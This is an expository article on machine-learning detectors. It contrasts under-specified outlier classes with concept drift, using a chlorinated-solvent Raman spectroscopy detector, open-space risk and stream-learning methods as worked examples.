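# Under-specified outlier classes and concept drift: when retraining repairs a detector and when the method itself must be robust

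## Detectors, outliers and changing data: the basic terms

In machine learning, a detector is a program that separates one class of interest from everything else. Examples include spam filters, network intrusion alarms, and camera systems that find faulty parts on an assembly line. Most detectors learn from examples. Engineers collect items whose class they already know, and an algorithm finds a rule that reproduces those classes.

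Detectors often get worse in use, and this can happen in two ways. One is concept drift, in which the class of interest changes, so that a rule that was right last year is wrong today. The other is an under-specified outlier class, in which the class of interest stays the same but the training examples of "everything else" left out kinds of item that turn up later, so the detector has no sound basis for classifying them. The detector's owner sees more mistakes in both cases, though the two problems may need different repairs. Researchers disagree about whether missing outliers are really a separate problem from drift.

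### A device that sorts solvents

How a laboratory removes and disposes of a waste solvent depends on whether the solvent is chlorinated, meaning that its molecules contain chlorine. The label on the bottle usually shows this, but people mislabel bottles and contaminate their contents. Glavin and Madden (2018), in *Analysis of the Effect of Unexpected Outliers*, work they first presented in 2009, tested whether software could recognise a chlorinated solvent from its Raman spectrum. An instrument records this spectrum by shining a laser on the sample and measuring the light that comes back. The pattern depends on how the molecules vibrate, so it can be used to identify the chemical. The software receives the spectrum as a long list of numbers, one for each point on the curve.

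Their main dataset holds 230 spectra, 154 from samples that contain a chlorinated solvent such as chloroform and 76 from samples that do not. Only 30 samples are pure; the rest are mixtures of two to five solvents, at concentrations close to those in industrial laboratories.

### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

A detector could score perfectly on the examples it learned from by memorising them, so researchers usually divide their data and test the detector on the part it has not seen. Glavin and Madden shuffled their spectra and used 67% as training data, from which the algorithm learned its rule, and the remaining 33% as test data, on which they counted its mistakes. They did this ten times with different shuffles and averaged the results.

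A test score predicts how the detector will do in the laboratory only if the samples there resemble the test samples. Formally, the training data and later data must come from the same probability distribution, meaning that the same kinds of sample turn up with the same frequencies. Glavin's master's thesis, *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2009), notes that theoretical results need this assumption and that it often fails in practice. *Robustness quantification* (2025) distinguishes the training distribution from the test distribution and remarks that researchers often assume the two are equal without saying so.

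A random split cannot reveal a violation. Suppose someone randomly divides the 230 spectra into two sets. The collection has no spectrum of table sugar, so neither set has one, and the test score does not show what the device would do with sugar. Repeating the split many times gives a steadier estimate of performance on this collection, but every run has the same omissions.

One can check whether two datasets come from the same distribution by training a separate classifier to guess which set each item belongs to. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applies this check to a collection of children's chest X-rays, scoring the classifier by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.542, close to chance, between two parts of the training pool that shared no patients, and 0.697 between the pool and the official test set. Because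 of this difference, a shortcut that worked within the pool, predicting the diagnosis from properties of the image files alone, failed on the official test set. Testing on a random split of the pool would have made a model that used the shortcut appear able to diagnose patients.

Scores can fall a long way, though how far depends on the application. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports that a set of sensor-based classifiers had a median precision of 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on devices absent from training, and 0.532 on people absent from training. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on new devices and new people, so an engineer who used that score to choose between them could have picked the wrong model. The study therefore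 treats a random-split score as an upper bound on what the data allow, which seems the right way to read such scores elsewhere too.

### Target class and outlier class

The target class is the one that the detector learns to recognise and that the training data characterise well. Everything else is the outlier class, whose training examples are also called negative examples. For the solvent device, the targets are chlorinated solvents and the outliers are all other substances. The 76 non-chlorinated spectra are a small and not very varied selection of those outliers. *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis* (2020), a later study of the same kind of task, calls the negative class "much more poorly defined than the positive class".

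According to *One-Class Classification* (2013), a dataset may have no outlier examples, very few, or many that still do not represent the whole outlier class. The solvent data have the last problem. A chemist could easily add another hundred non-chlorinated spectra, but they would still come only from solvents that happened to be on the shelf.

The target class is the one that the training data cover well, whether or not it is the class the detector is meant to find. In the solvent device the target is the hazardous material, but often the well-covered class is the harmless one. A company that monitors a machine has many recordings of normal running and hardly any of breakdowns, so normal running is the target. In a network security detector the target may likewise be ordinary traffic, with attacks as the outliers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*,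 give the example of a "not-hotdog detector", which has to define hotdogs clearly because steaks, rice, cats and dogs are all anomalies by comparison.

### Two-class and one-sided classifiers

There are two broad ways to build the rule. A two-class classifier learns a boundary between target examples and outlier examples. With the solvent data, it learns whatever distinguishes the chlorinated spectra from those particular 76 others. A one-sided classifier (also called a one-class classifier) models the target class and rejects whatever does not fit. It needs no outlier examples, although some versions use them to tighten the boundary.

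Glavin illustrates the weakness of the two-class design with vegetables. A classifier trained only to tell carrots from potatoes must label a turnip as one or the other. The solvent device differs slightly because it has a class for everything else, but it has a similar problem. Its training examples determine where the boundary lies, so a substance unlike any of them still falls on one side or the other, and which side may be nearly arbitrary.

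A one-sided classifier's boundary is harder to place because it has examples on only one side. Glavin and Madden therefore expected the two-class design, which has more information to work with, to do better when the outlier examples are representative. *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Spectroscopy Data Using Deep Learning and Data Synthesis* credits the one-sided design with "inherent robustness" to new outliers, but this claim is argued from the design and needs experimental support. A one-sided classifier will also accept an unfamiliar substance if its spectrum is close to the chlorinated ones.

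### What can change: P(x) and P(y|x)

To say precisely what has changed when a detector fails, statisticians use two quantities. Let x be an input, here a spectrum, and y its label, here "chlorinated" or "not chlorinated". P(x) is the distribution of inputs: how likely each spectrum is to arrive at the device. P(y|x), which one reads as "the probability of y given x", is the probability that a particular input carries a particular label. For a clean spectrum of pure chloroform, the probability of "chlorinated" is practically 1. For a noisy spectrum of a weak mixture it may be well below that. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

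P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

**Dataset shift** is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on data that are half spam, when only a tenth of real email is spam. This difference can change P(y|x) even if the meaning of "spam" stays the same. A message whose wording is equally common in spam and legitimate mail is spam half the time in the training data, but only a tenth of the time in the real inbox. A change of proportions makes practically no difference to P(y|x) for inputs that leave almost no doubt about their label, such as the clean chloroform spectrum.

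**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks very different from the cats in the training data. The solvent device would undergo covariate shift if its laboratory began to send it mostly toluene. It would receive different spectra, but the same chemistry would determine their labels.

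**Concept drift**, in the narrow sense that matters for retraining, is a change over time in P(y|x) because different inputs now count as targets. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant, and articles about holiday homes are not. Then the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, and the labels swap. The same articles keep arriving, so P(x) need not change, in which case a monitor that tracks only the inputs would detect nothing. In chemical detection, new regulations can cause this kind of drift even though the chemistry stays the same. If a new rule sent brominated solvents to the same disposal route as the current targets, and the device had to flag everything on that route, spectra previously labelled "reject" would now be labelled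 "accept".

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" as the general term and "concept shift" for a change in how inputs relate to labels, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Many authors instead use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) adopts that broad definition because so many publications already do. Gama and colleagues also define the term broadly, but they call a change in P(y|x) "real" concept drift and a change in the inputs "virtual" concept drift. So when two papers disagree about whether a failure is concept drift, they may only be defining the term differently.

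### Counting mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is an outlier that it labels as a target, and a false rejection is a target that it labels as an outlier. A third of the 230 spectra makes a test set of 76, of which 51 are chlorinated and 25 are not. Suppose that a detector sorts them as follows (the decisions are invented, for the sake of the arithmetic):

| | Accepted as chlorinated | Rejected | Total |
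|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinated (targets) | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Not chlorinated (outliers) | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The error rate is the share of test examples that the detector gets wrong, which is 3 + 5 = 8 out of 76, or 10.5%. The false rejection rate is the share of targets that it rejects, 3 out of 51, or 5.9%. The false acceptance rate is the share of outliers that it accepts, 5 out of 25, or 20%. The balanced error rate is the average of these two rates, 12.9%, and gives both classes equal weight however many examples each has.

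The plain error rate depends heavily on the mix of classes. A detector that accepted every sample would have an error rate of only 32.9% on this test set, because two thirds of the samples are targets. Its balanced error rate would be 50%, the same as for tossing a coin. Now suppose the detector in the table were used in a laboratory where only a tenth of the waste is chlorinated. If it still wrongly accepted 20% of outliers and wrongly rejected 5.9% of targets, its plain error rate would rise to 18.6% because far more of the samples would be outliers, while its balanced error rate would stay the same. Glavin and Madden report plain error rates and list the share of targets in each dataset beside them, because readers need both to interpret the results.

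Neither measure reflects how serious each kind of error is, which again depends on the choice of target. With the solvent device, a false rejection puts chlorinated waste into the wrong stream, while a false acceptance only sends harmless waste to the stricter one. In a security detector whose target is ordinary traffic, a false acceptance is more serious because it lets an attack through, while a false rejection is a false alarm.

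### Retrain or replace

Once a detector is in use, its owner seldom has a table like the one above. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that true labels often arrive late or never, so operators watch the inputs instead. They add that seeing the inputs shift does not tell operators how the shift affects the model. Even an owner who knows that the detector is making more mistakes may not know why.

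When a detector begins to fail, its owner has to decide whether to retrain it on newer examples or replace the method. If the concept has changed, the owner has to supply new information. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that later learning is unavoidable. Glavin and Madden considered the opposite case, in which the concept is static but the detector meets an "unexpected" outlier, a non-target from outside the training distribution. They grant that retraining might be possible if someone finds the problem cases and labels them correctly, but they wanted classifiers that are robust without it.

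## The case that missing outliers are a separate problem

Glavin and Madden prefer a robust classifier to retraining because they see missing outliers as a separate problem, not a kind of concept drift. They presented the paper at the Irish Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science on 19–21 August 2009. Glavin records that it won the conference's best paper award, and he made the same argument at greater length in his thesis that December. Springer published the paper in the conference volume in 2010, and the 2018 version is a copy posted online.

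### A static concept and a poor sample

Glavin defines an unexpected outlier as a non-target from outside the training distribution. A spectrum of sucrose qualifies, but a new recording of toluene does not, because toluene is one of the solvents in the collection. The definition also excludes unfamiliar targets, such as a chlorinated solvent absent from the collection. If a detector missed such a solvent, the cause would be a different fault, a poor sample of targets.

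Ordinary classifiers depend on two assumptions, which Glavin takes from earlier work by Munroe and Madden. The closed-set assumption is that every input belongs to one of the classes the designer specified. The good-distribution assumption is that the training data include representative examples of each class. The turnip violates the closed-set assumption. The solvent device satisfies it, since every substance is either chlorinated or not, but its 76 outlier spectra violate the good-distribution assumption. Having a class for everything else does not fix this. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) argues that such a "background or garbage class" is not enough to deal with unknown inputs.

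Outlier examples can be plentiful and still not represent every kind of outlier. Suppose a designer trains a two-class classifier on Shakespeare's texts and on excerpts from other English playwrights and poets. Glavin expects it to be unreliable on today's newspaper or a Russian novel, since whatever distinguishes Shakespeare from other English poets need not distinguish him from a journalist. For machine faults, examples are also scarce, and nobody can list all the ways a machine might fail. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) quote Zhou and Huang on the asymmetry between the two classes: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way."

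Glavin and Madden conclude that if designers know beforehand that their data characterise the outlier class poorly, they must accept that the classifier will eventually receive something from outside those data. Suppose that one sample in 500 is of a kind missing from training. The chance of meeting at least one such sample is 1 − 0.998ⁿ after n samples, which is about 18% after 100 samples, 86% after 1,000 and 99.8% after 3,000. The rate stays at one in 500 throughout, and the correct labels do not change either, since sucrose was never a chlorinated solvent. In this sense the concept is static, and longer use only makes it more likely that a gap in the training data will show.

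This argument has the advantage of applying before anything has gone wrong. At training time, a developer can see that 76 spectra do not cover all other chemicals and can choose a method accordingly, but cannot know how a future regulation will redefine hazardous waste.

Glavin rejects transfer learning as a remedy for unexpected outliers. Transfer learning uses labelled data from one task to improve performance on a related task, and some researchers recommend it when test data come from a new distribution. For example, someone who has many labelled pages from university websites, but few from a new site, can reuse part of what a classifier learned from the university pages. Glavin argues that unexpected outliers belong to the original task, not a parallel one, and are missing because "everything else" is too vast to represent, so he sees no knowledge to transfer that would help with them.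 His argument is persuasive for outliers that nobody could foresee, but weaker where people can guess what is missing. A laboratory that expects sugars, for instance, could obtain labelled sugar spectra from someone else's collection.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Li, Liu and Ng (2010), in *Negative Training Data can be Harmful to Text Classification*, state the problem formally. Let P(x | target) be the distribution of inputs among targets alone, and P(x | outlier) the distribution among outliers alone. Comparing the training data with the data that the detector meets in use:

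- P_train(x | target) = P_use(x | target)
- P_train(x | outlier) ≠ P_use(x | outlier)
- P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x)

The two outlier distributions may differ arbitrarily. One of their examples is a spam filter that a university trains and a company uses. Spam is much the same in both places, but the legitimate mail, which is the outlier class here, can be quite different. Fei and Liu (2015), in *Social Media Text Classification under Negative Covariate Shift*, apply the same formulation to a researcher who wants posts about one political issue. The researcher labels irrelevant posts on a few other topics, but then posts about sport appear, and the classifier may label them arbitrarily.

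The three lines are consistent when every input has one correct label. Where targets and outliers can produce the same input, a new kind of outlier may also change P(y|x). Suppose that in every thousand samples, 8 chlorinated samples and 2 others give the same faint, noisy spectrum, so the probability of "chlorinated" given that spectrum is 0.8. The laboratory then starts to handle a new non-chlorinated substance that gives this spectrum 8 times in every thousand samples. If the original 10 samples still arrive, 8 of 18 are now chlorinated, and the probability falls to 0.44. The best label for that spectrum has changed even though the definition of "chlorinated" has not. It is therefore safest to claim that the concept is static with respect to a sample's contents, and to extend that claim to the spectrum only as far as the contents can be identified from it.

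The formal statement also limits the sense in which missing outliers are a separate problem. Fei and Liu treat the problem as a special case of covariate shift, because the inputs change and the labelling rule does not. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift from "semantic shift", which it links to test data with unseen classes. Sucrose could fit either description. It is a new class if the classes are substances, and an unusual input if the only classes are "chlorinated" and "not chlorinated". Both descriptions are compatible with Glavin and Madden's position, because they separate missing outliers only from concept drift and from the problems that transfer learning addresses.

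Even if the problem is treated as a kind of covariate shift, the usual correction does not solve it. That correction estimates how common each kind of input is in use and weights the training examples to match. If toluene became three times as common, the device's owner could count each toluene spectrum three times, but no weighting of solvent spectra will produce a spectrum of sucrose. Fei and Liu add that the correction needs the test data at training time, while a system that classifies a continuous stream of posts cannot keep training. *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* (2022) gives a similar reason for studying shifts in the outlier class, which is that the outliers may keep changing when nobody can retrain the model at every step.

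### Why a two-class boundary accepts unfamiliar outliers

*Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of methods for recognising unknown classes, explains that a conventional classifier divides the whole feature space (all possible measurements) among the known classes, so it assigns one of those classes even to samples unlike any in its training data.

A support vector machine, one of the two-class methods that Glavin and Madden tested, places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the training classes. In the simplest version the boundary is a flat plane, and each side extends without limit. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate this with a dog detector whose negative examples are frogs and birds. A raccoon that falls on the dog side of the plane gets the label "dog", however far it is from the training dogs.

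Suppose a detector takes two measurements of each sample. The training targets cluster around (8, 2) and the training outliers around (2, 2), so the detector learns to ignore the second measurement and accept any sample whose first measurement exceeds 5. The detector calculates its confidence that a sample is a target with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the first measurement minus 5.

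| Sample | Measurements | s | Probability of "target" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical target | (8, 2) | 3 | 95.3% |
| Sample on the boundary | (5, 2) | 0 | 50% |
| Unfamiliar outlier | (12, 40) | 7 | 99.9% |

The detector is more confident about the unfamiliar outlier than about a typical target. The outlier's second measurement, 40, is clearly strange, but the detector does not use it because that measurement did not help separate the training classes. Boult and colleagues make the general point that "uncertain is not unknown". Abstaining on low-confidence inputs would not help here, because the detector would set aside the sample on the boundary and accept the one at (12, 40).

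ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, have the same weakness. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that they almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Units in a ReLU network pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a different linear function in each region of its input space. Along a straight line leading away from the data, a single linear function eventually applies. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate, and the probability of the class whose score grows fastest approaches 100%.

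However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded. Glavin and Madden bounded their spectra by rescaling each one to heights between zero and one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network by adding an extra class whose score dominates the others far from the data. High confidence in a wrong label is thus a common but avoidable risk of two-class methods.

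K-nearest neighbours, the other two-class method in Glavin and Madden's tests, also accepts unfamiliar outliers, although it has no plane. It gives a sample the majority label of the k closest training examples, however far away they are. If the training spectra closest to sucrose are chlorinated mixtures, the device accepts sucrose as chlorinated.

### The one-sided nearest-neighbour rule

The one-sided version of k-nearest neighbours compares a new sample's distance from the targets with the targets' distances from one another. Glavin and Madden based their version on one that Munroe and Madden had used to recognise vehicle models. For a new sample A, the rule works as follows:

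1. Find the m targets nearest to A. The average distance from A to these targets is D1.
2. For each of these targets, find its own k nearest neighbours among the other targets. The average of these distances is D2.
3. Divide D1 by D2. If the result is above a chosen threshold, reject A as an outlier. If it is below, accept A as a target.

Suppose m and k are both 2 and the threshold is 1.5. The two targets nearest to A are B, at a distance of 2.8, and C, at 3.2, so D1 is 3.0. B's two nearest neighbours are 1.0 and 1.2 away, and C's are 1.2 and 1.4 away, so D2 is 1.2. The ratio is 3.0/1.2 = 2.5, and the rule rejects A. In a region where the targets were more spread out and D2 was 2.5, the same D1 would give a ratio of 1.2, and the rule would accept A.

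The ratio makes the rule sensitive to how tightly the targets cluster. Glavin also describes an older method, by Datta, that applies one distance limit to the whole dataset. Datta measures the distance from each training target to the nearest other target and uses the largest of these distances as the limit. If a single isolated target lay 5 units from its nearest neighbour, the limit would be 5. The method would then accept sample A, which is 2.8 units from the nearest training target, even though the targets around it are much closer together than that.

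The rule can reject kinds of outlier that nobody has seen because it accepts only a bounded region. D2 depends on distances between stored targets, so it has a maximum. If that maximum is 2.5 and the threshold is 1.5, the rule rejects every sample whose D1 is above 3.75, in any direction. In the earlier two-measurement example, the outlier at (12, 40) is about 38 units from the targets. If the targets are about 1 unit apart, the ratio is about 38, and the rule rejects the sample. This reasoning assumes straight-line distance. For the solvents, Glavin and Madden used cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two spectra but not their overall heights, so the rule can reject a spectrum only if its shape differs from those of the targets.

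These three steps don't use the outlier examples, so a poor sample of outliers cannot distort them, though it could still affect the settings. Glavin and Madden tested values of 1 or 2 for m and k and 1, 1.5 or 2 for the threshold on parts of the training data, and kept the combination with the lowest error estimate. Their training sets contained both classes, so the familiar outliers could influence the choice of threshold. With only twelve combinations, this could do little harm. In their experiments, the one-sided rule degraded much less than the two-class methods when unexpected outliers were added to the test set.

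### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues later gave a measure of how much unsupported territory a detector accepts. Their field, open-set recognition, deals with classifiers that meet classes in use that were absent from training. They call the space far from any known data "open space", and define open-space risk as the share of the accepted region that is open:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

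Here f(x) is 1 if the detector accepts the input x and 0 if it rejects it. O is the open space that the detector accepts, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training targets.

Suppose the targets and their close surroundings cover an area of 20 in a flat disc of 1,000. A straight boundary through the middle, with the targets on one side, accepts 500, of which 480 is open, so its risk is 480/500 = 0.96. A one-sided rule that accepts 25, including those 20, has a risk of 5/25 = 0.2. If the disc grows to 4,000, the straight boundary accepts 2,000 and its risk rises to 0.99, while the one-sided rule's risk stays at 0.2.

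A detector could keep this risk very low by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise it together with the error on the training data:

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

R_E is the training error and λ sets its weight. Their formal definition of the problem also includes negative classes that appear only in testing, which correspond to Glavin and Madden's unexpected outliers.

The measure counts volume without accounting for where outliers will actually appear. Scheirer and colleagues defend this with the principle of indifference, since far from the data there is no reason to think one label more likely than another. They do not specify where "far" begins. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes a later version in which open space is everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training samples. Datta's fixed limit defines such balls around the targets,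 while Glavin and Madden's ratio in effect lets the radius vary with the local spacing.

Leaving out the negative examples does not by itself make a detector robust, because open-space risk can remain. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a one-sided support vector machine with a flat boundary still accepts everything on one side of it. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only the slab between the two. In the two-measurement example, a slab from 5 to 11 on the first measurement would reject the sample at (12, 40) but accept one at (8, 40). *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) notes that such a slab is still unbounded, and that later methods accept only regions of finite size.

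A detector can also learn from negative examples and still accept only a bounded region. Fei and Liu measure how similar each document is to the centre of the target documents, then train an ordinary two-class classifier on those similarities. The boundary is roughly a sphere around the targets, so outliers in any direction can fall outside it. In their tests this did far better than a one-class support vector machine. Glavin and Madden's diagnosis can therefore be right even where a one-sided classifier is not the best remedy. Their diagnosis implies that a detector needs a limit on how far from the known targets it will accept anything.

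### What the concession about retraining amounts to

Glavin and Madden concede that retraining might be possible, but it depends on finding the problem cases and labelling them correctly, and both are hard with unexpected outliers. The device labels sucrose like any other sample, perhaps with high confidence, so nobody has a particular reason to check it. Someone who finds the mistake can add sucrose to the training data, but the outlier class will still lack quinine and every other substance the laboratory has not yet tested.

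## The case that missing outliers are a form of drift

Researchers who study data streams, in which examples arrive one after another and a program keeps learning from them, already had a name for Glavin and Madden's problem, virtual drift. When a detector trained on solvents receives sucrose, its inputs have changed, and the natural response is to update it. If that is right, missing outliers need no separate theory, because methods for handling drift should cover them.

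### The history of the term

In their 2014 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Gama and colleagues trace virtual drift to Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993). Widmer and Kubat built a program, FLORA3, to learn concepts whose meaning depends on unstated circumstances. They called a change in the world itself real drift, as when fashion alters what counts as modern music, and a change that occurs only in the computer's model of the world virtual drift. Virtual drift can arise because the training examples come in a skewed order, with some kinds appearing much later than others, or because the features leave out something relevant.

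The skewed order is close to what Glavin and Madden describe. Widmer and Kubat imagine a robot that explores a foreign world by experiment and does not come across every kind of example. The robot's rules can fail when it enters a new area, even if nothing in that world has changed.

Missing features cause a different kind of failure. Growing a palm tree takes different techniques in Africa and on the Arctic Circle, so if a learner that does not record its location is moved from one to the other, the same inputs will need a different answer. *AUTOPILOT*, by Lindstrom, Delany and Mac Namee, describes a similar failure in a driving game. The classifier predicted a player's actions from the car's position, speed and acceleration and the previous action, but it did not receive the car's mass. With a heavy car, the player accelerated in about 90% of frames. When the experimenters switched to a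 light car with faster acceleration, this fell to about 6%, and the classifier's accuracy dropped sharply. If the classifier had received the mass and trained on both cars, one rule might have covered both.

Later authors mostly defined virtual drift in terms of probabilities. According to Gama and colleagues, Tsymbal (2004) used the term for a change in the data distribution that moves the decision boundary, while Delany and colleagues (2005) used it for drift that does not affect the target concept. Gama and colleagues first define it as a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, then settle on any change in P(x). Under the broader definition, a change can be both virtual and real. Lindstrom and colleagues apply the term to any drift that results from a change in the data distribution, and list missing features as a separate cause.

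Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) define drift more strictly in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*. Real drift changes P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed, and virtual drift changes P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. If virtual drift brings new inputs from classes the model already knows, they call it domain drift. Sucrose roughly fits this, since the device already has a class for substances that are not chlorinated. But domain drift also requires class proportions to stay the same, so the sucrose would have to replace other outliers rather than add to them.

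### Whether anything has changed over time

Drift normally means a change between two times. Under Gama and colleagues' broad definition, sucrose counts as drift if the first time is when chemists assembled the training collection and the second is a day when the detector is in use. But if sugar waste has always made up one in 500 of the laboratory's samples, nothing changes from one day of use to the next, and the laboratory's waste differs only from the training collection. A monitor that compared this month's inputs with last month's would not detect this mismatch, but one that compared them with the training data might. Widmer and Kubat's original definition suits this case better because it concerns what the learner has seen so far and does not require the world to change.

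Stream researchers also distinguish drift from isolated oddities. The survey by Gama and colleagues treats a one-off random deviation as an outlier that calls for no adaptation. Žliobaitė's 2010 overview, *Learning under Concept Drift*, warns that the early examples of a gradual drift are easy to mistake for noise. Under this distinction, sucrose spectra would count as drift if they arrived regularly, but a single one would not. This is awkward for the drift view, because an under-specified outlier class may contain thousands of substances that each turn up once. A method that waits for a pattern before it adapts would not adapt to any of them.

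Calling the problem virtual drift does not solve it either. Gama and colleagues concentrate on real drift and refer readers to other surveys for novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike any seen before.

### Expansionary and zoom-in drift

Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, try to settle the terminology by separating real from virtual drift according to whether the correct boundary changes among inputs the model has already processed. If it does, the drift is real. If it stays the same and the model only has to handle new inputs, the drift is virtual. They then divide virtual drift by where the new inputs fall.

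In zoom-in virtual drift, the inputs concentrate in a region that the training data covered thinly. The model's boundary there is rough, which did little harm while such inputs were rare. Suppose only three of the solvent device's 76 outlier spectra come from a certain mixture, and the laboratory then starts sending almost exclusively that mixture. The correct labels have not changed, but the device now needs a more precise boundary around that mixture.

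In expansionary virtual drift, inputs come from a region where the model has had no data. The drift is pure if every new input comes from that region, and mixed if familiar inputs keep arriving too.

An unexpected outlier usually belongs to mixed expansionary drift. For example, sucrose spectra lie away from the solvent spectra, and toluene still arrives alongside them. The rare mixture is not an unexpected outlier in Glavin's sense, because the training distribution already includes it. Reweighting cannot help with sucrose but could help with the mixture. The device's owner could give the three existing mixture spectra more weight or collect more of them.

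### Forgetting old examples or adding to them

FLORA3 handles drift by learning from a window of recent examples, on the assumption that older ones are more likely to reflect an outdated context. If its accuracy over the last 20 examples falls below a set level, 70% in the experiments, it can shorten the window by a fifth by dropping the oldest examples. This makes sense when the concept has changed, because the old labels would now lead it to learn the wrong rule. But if the examples have only arrived in a skewed order, the program discards correct information. Widmer and Kubat reduced this loss by having FLORA3 store its old hypotheses and try them again when it detects possible drift.

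Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, object to treating every drift this way. Methods for real drift often reset and retrain the classifier, but earlier examples may still be valid after virtual drift, so Wang et al. recommend adjusting the existing classifier instead. For a change in P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within a class, they cite Elwell and Polikar's claim that such drift occurs because the current data incompletely represent the true distribution, and that the model simply needs supplementary data.

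As Wang and colleagues report it, Elwell and Polikar's claim nearly matches Glavin and Madden's diagnosis, but it comes with the remedy that Glavin and Madden wanted to avoid. That remedy depends on someone being able to get the supplementary data. Wang and colleagues point out that techniques for virtual drift can work without feedback on the classifier's performance. A program could detect without labels that sucrose spectra are unfamiliar, but someone would have to establish that they were not chlorinated before the program could add them to the outlier class.

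Cossu and colleagues tested how useful old examples are after each kind of drift, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the virtual-drift test, a neural network classified digits as odd or even. It trained on two new digits at a time, one odd and one even, until it had covered all ten. In the real-drift test, all ten digits were present throughout but the question changed, for example from whether a digit was odd to whether it was greater than four. One version of the network used replay, which stored up to 500 old images and mixed ten of them into each batch of ten new ones. Another version trained only on the new images.

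After each stage, they tested the network on everything it had learned so far. The scores below are averages of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct labels and 0 for guessing.

| | Virtual drift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|
| With replay | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Without replay | 0.46 | 0.24 |

After virtual drift, replay doubled the score, because the network without it forgot the earlier digits. The low scores after real drift are less informative, because they include tests on earlier questions whose answers contradict the current one, and no single model could answer them all correctly. More importantly, replay also made it hard for the network to learn to answer the current question, because the old images were still labeled with answers to the previous question, which contradicted the new labels.

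This experiment is easier than the problem of unexpected outliers because the network received the correct label for every new image. Cossu and colleagues had also converted the images into 30 features with a tool that they trained on the whole collection, so the features already reflected digits that the network had not yet been trained on. The result supports keeping old examples once the new ones have labels, but it does not show how well a detector would perform before the new examples are labeled.

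Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, built both responses into one classifier. It represents each class by a set of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters with a centre and a spread. When a labelled example arrives, the classifier proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the Gaussian of that class that fits the example best, and adjusts it slightly to take account of the example.
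2. If the example fits worse than a threshold, which starts at the worst fit among the training examples, it creates a new Gaussian there.
3. If its error rate has risen far enough, it collects recent examples and trains a new model from scratch. Meanwhile it can use an old model from its store, if one suits the new data.

Adding new Gaussians is meant to handle virtual drift, and starting afresh is meant to handle severe real drift. The classifier was significantly more accurate than nine of its eleven competitors across seven synthetic and three real datasets. The other two competitors were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

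Oliveira and colleagues then removed one mechanism at a time and repeated the tests on the synthetic data. Adjusting and adding Gaussians gave a slight but significant improvement on four of the seven datasets, mostly those with virtual drift. Starting again gave a significant improvement on all seven, with the largest on a dataset whose drift was entirely virtual. That result is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep old knowledge after virtual drift. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that if a new concept is easy to learn from scratch, relearning it may be faster than adjusting the old model. That dataset has two features, and the classifier needed 200 examples to start again. An owner whose labelled examples took months to collect would lose much more by discarding them.

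The classifier is also limited in handling unexpected outliers. It needs the true label of every example. To avoid learning from mislabelled data, it ignores an example when nearly all of its five nearest neighbours belong to another class. This filter could also exclude the first few spectra of a new kind of outlier if their nearest neighbours were chlorinated.

How much a classifier has to unlearn depends on its design. Oliveira and colleagues compared two earlier methods on data in which a known class appeared in a new region. What the method that used Gaussians had learned was incomplete, but almost all of it was still correct. The other method had learned a wrong boundary and had to correct it. So the boundary a classifier learned from old examples can be wrong even when those examples are still valid.

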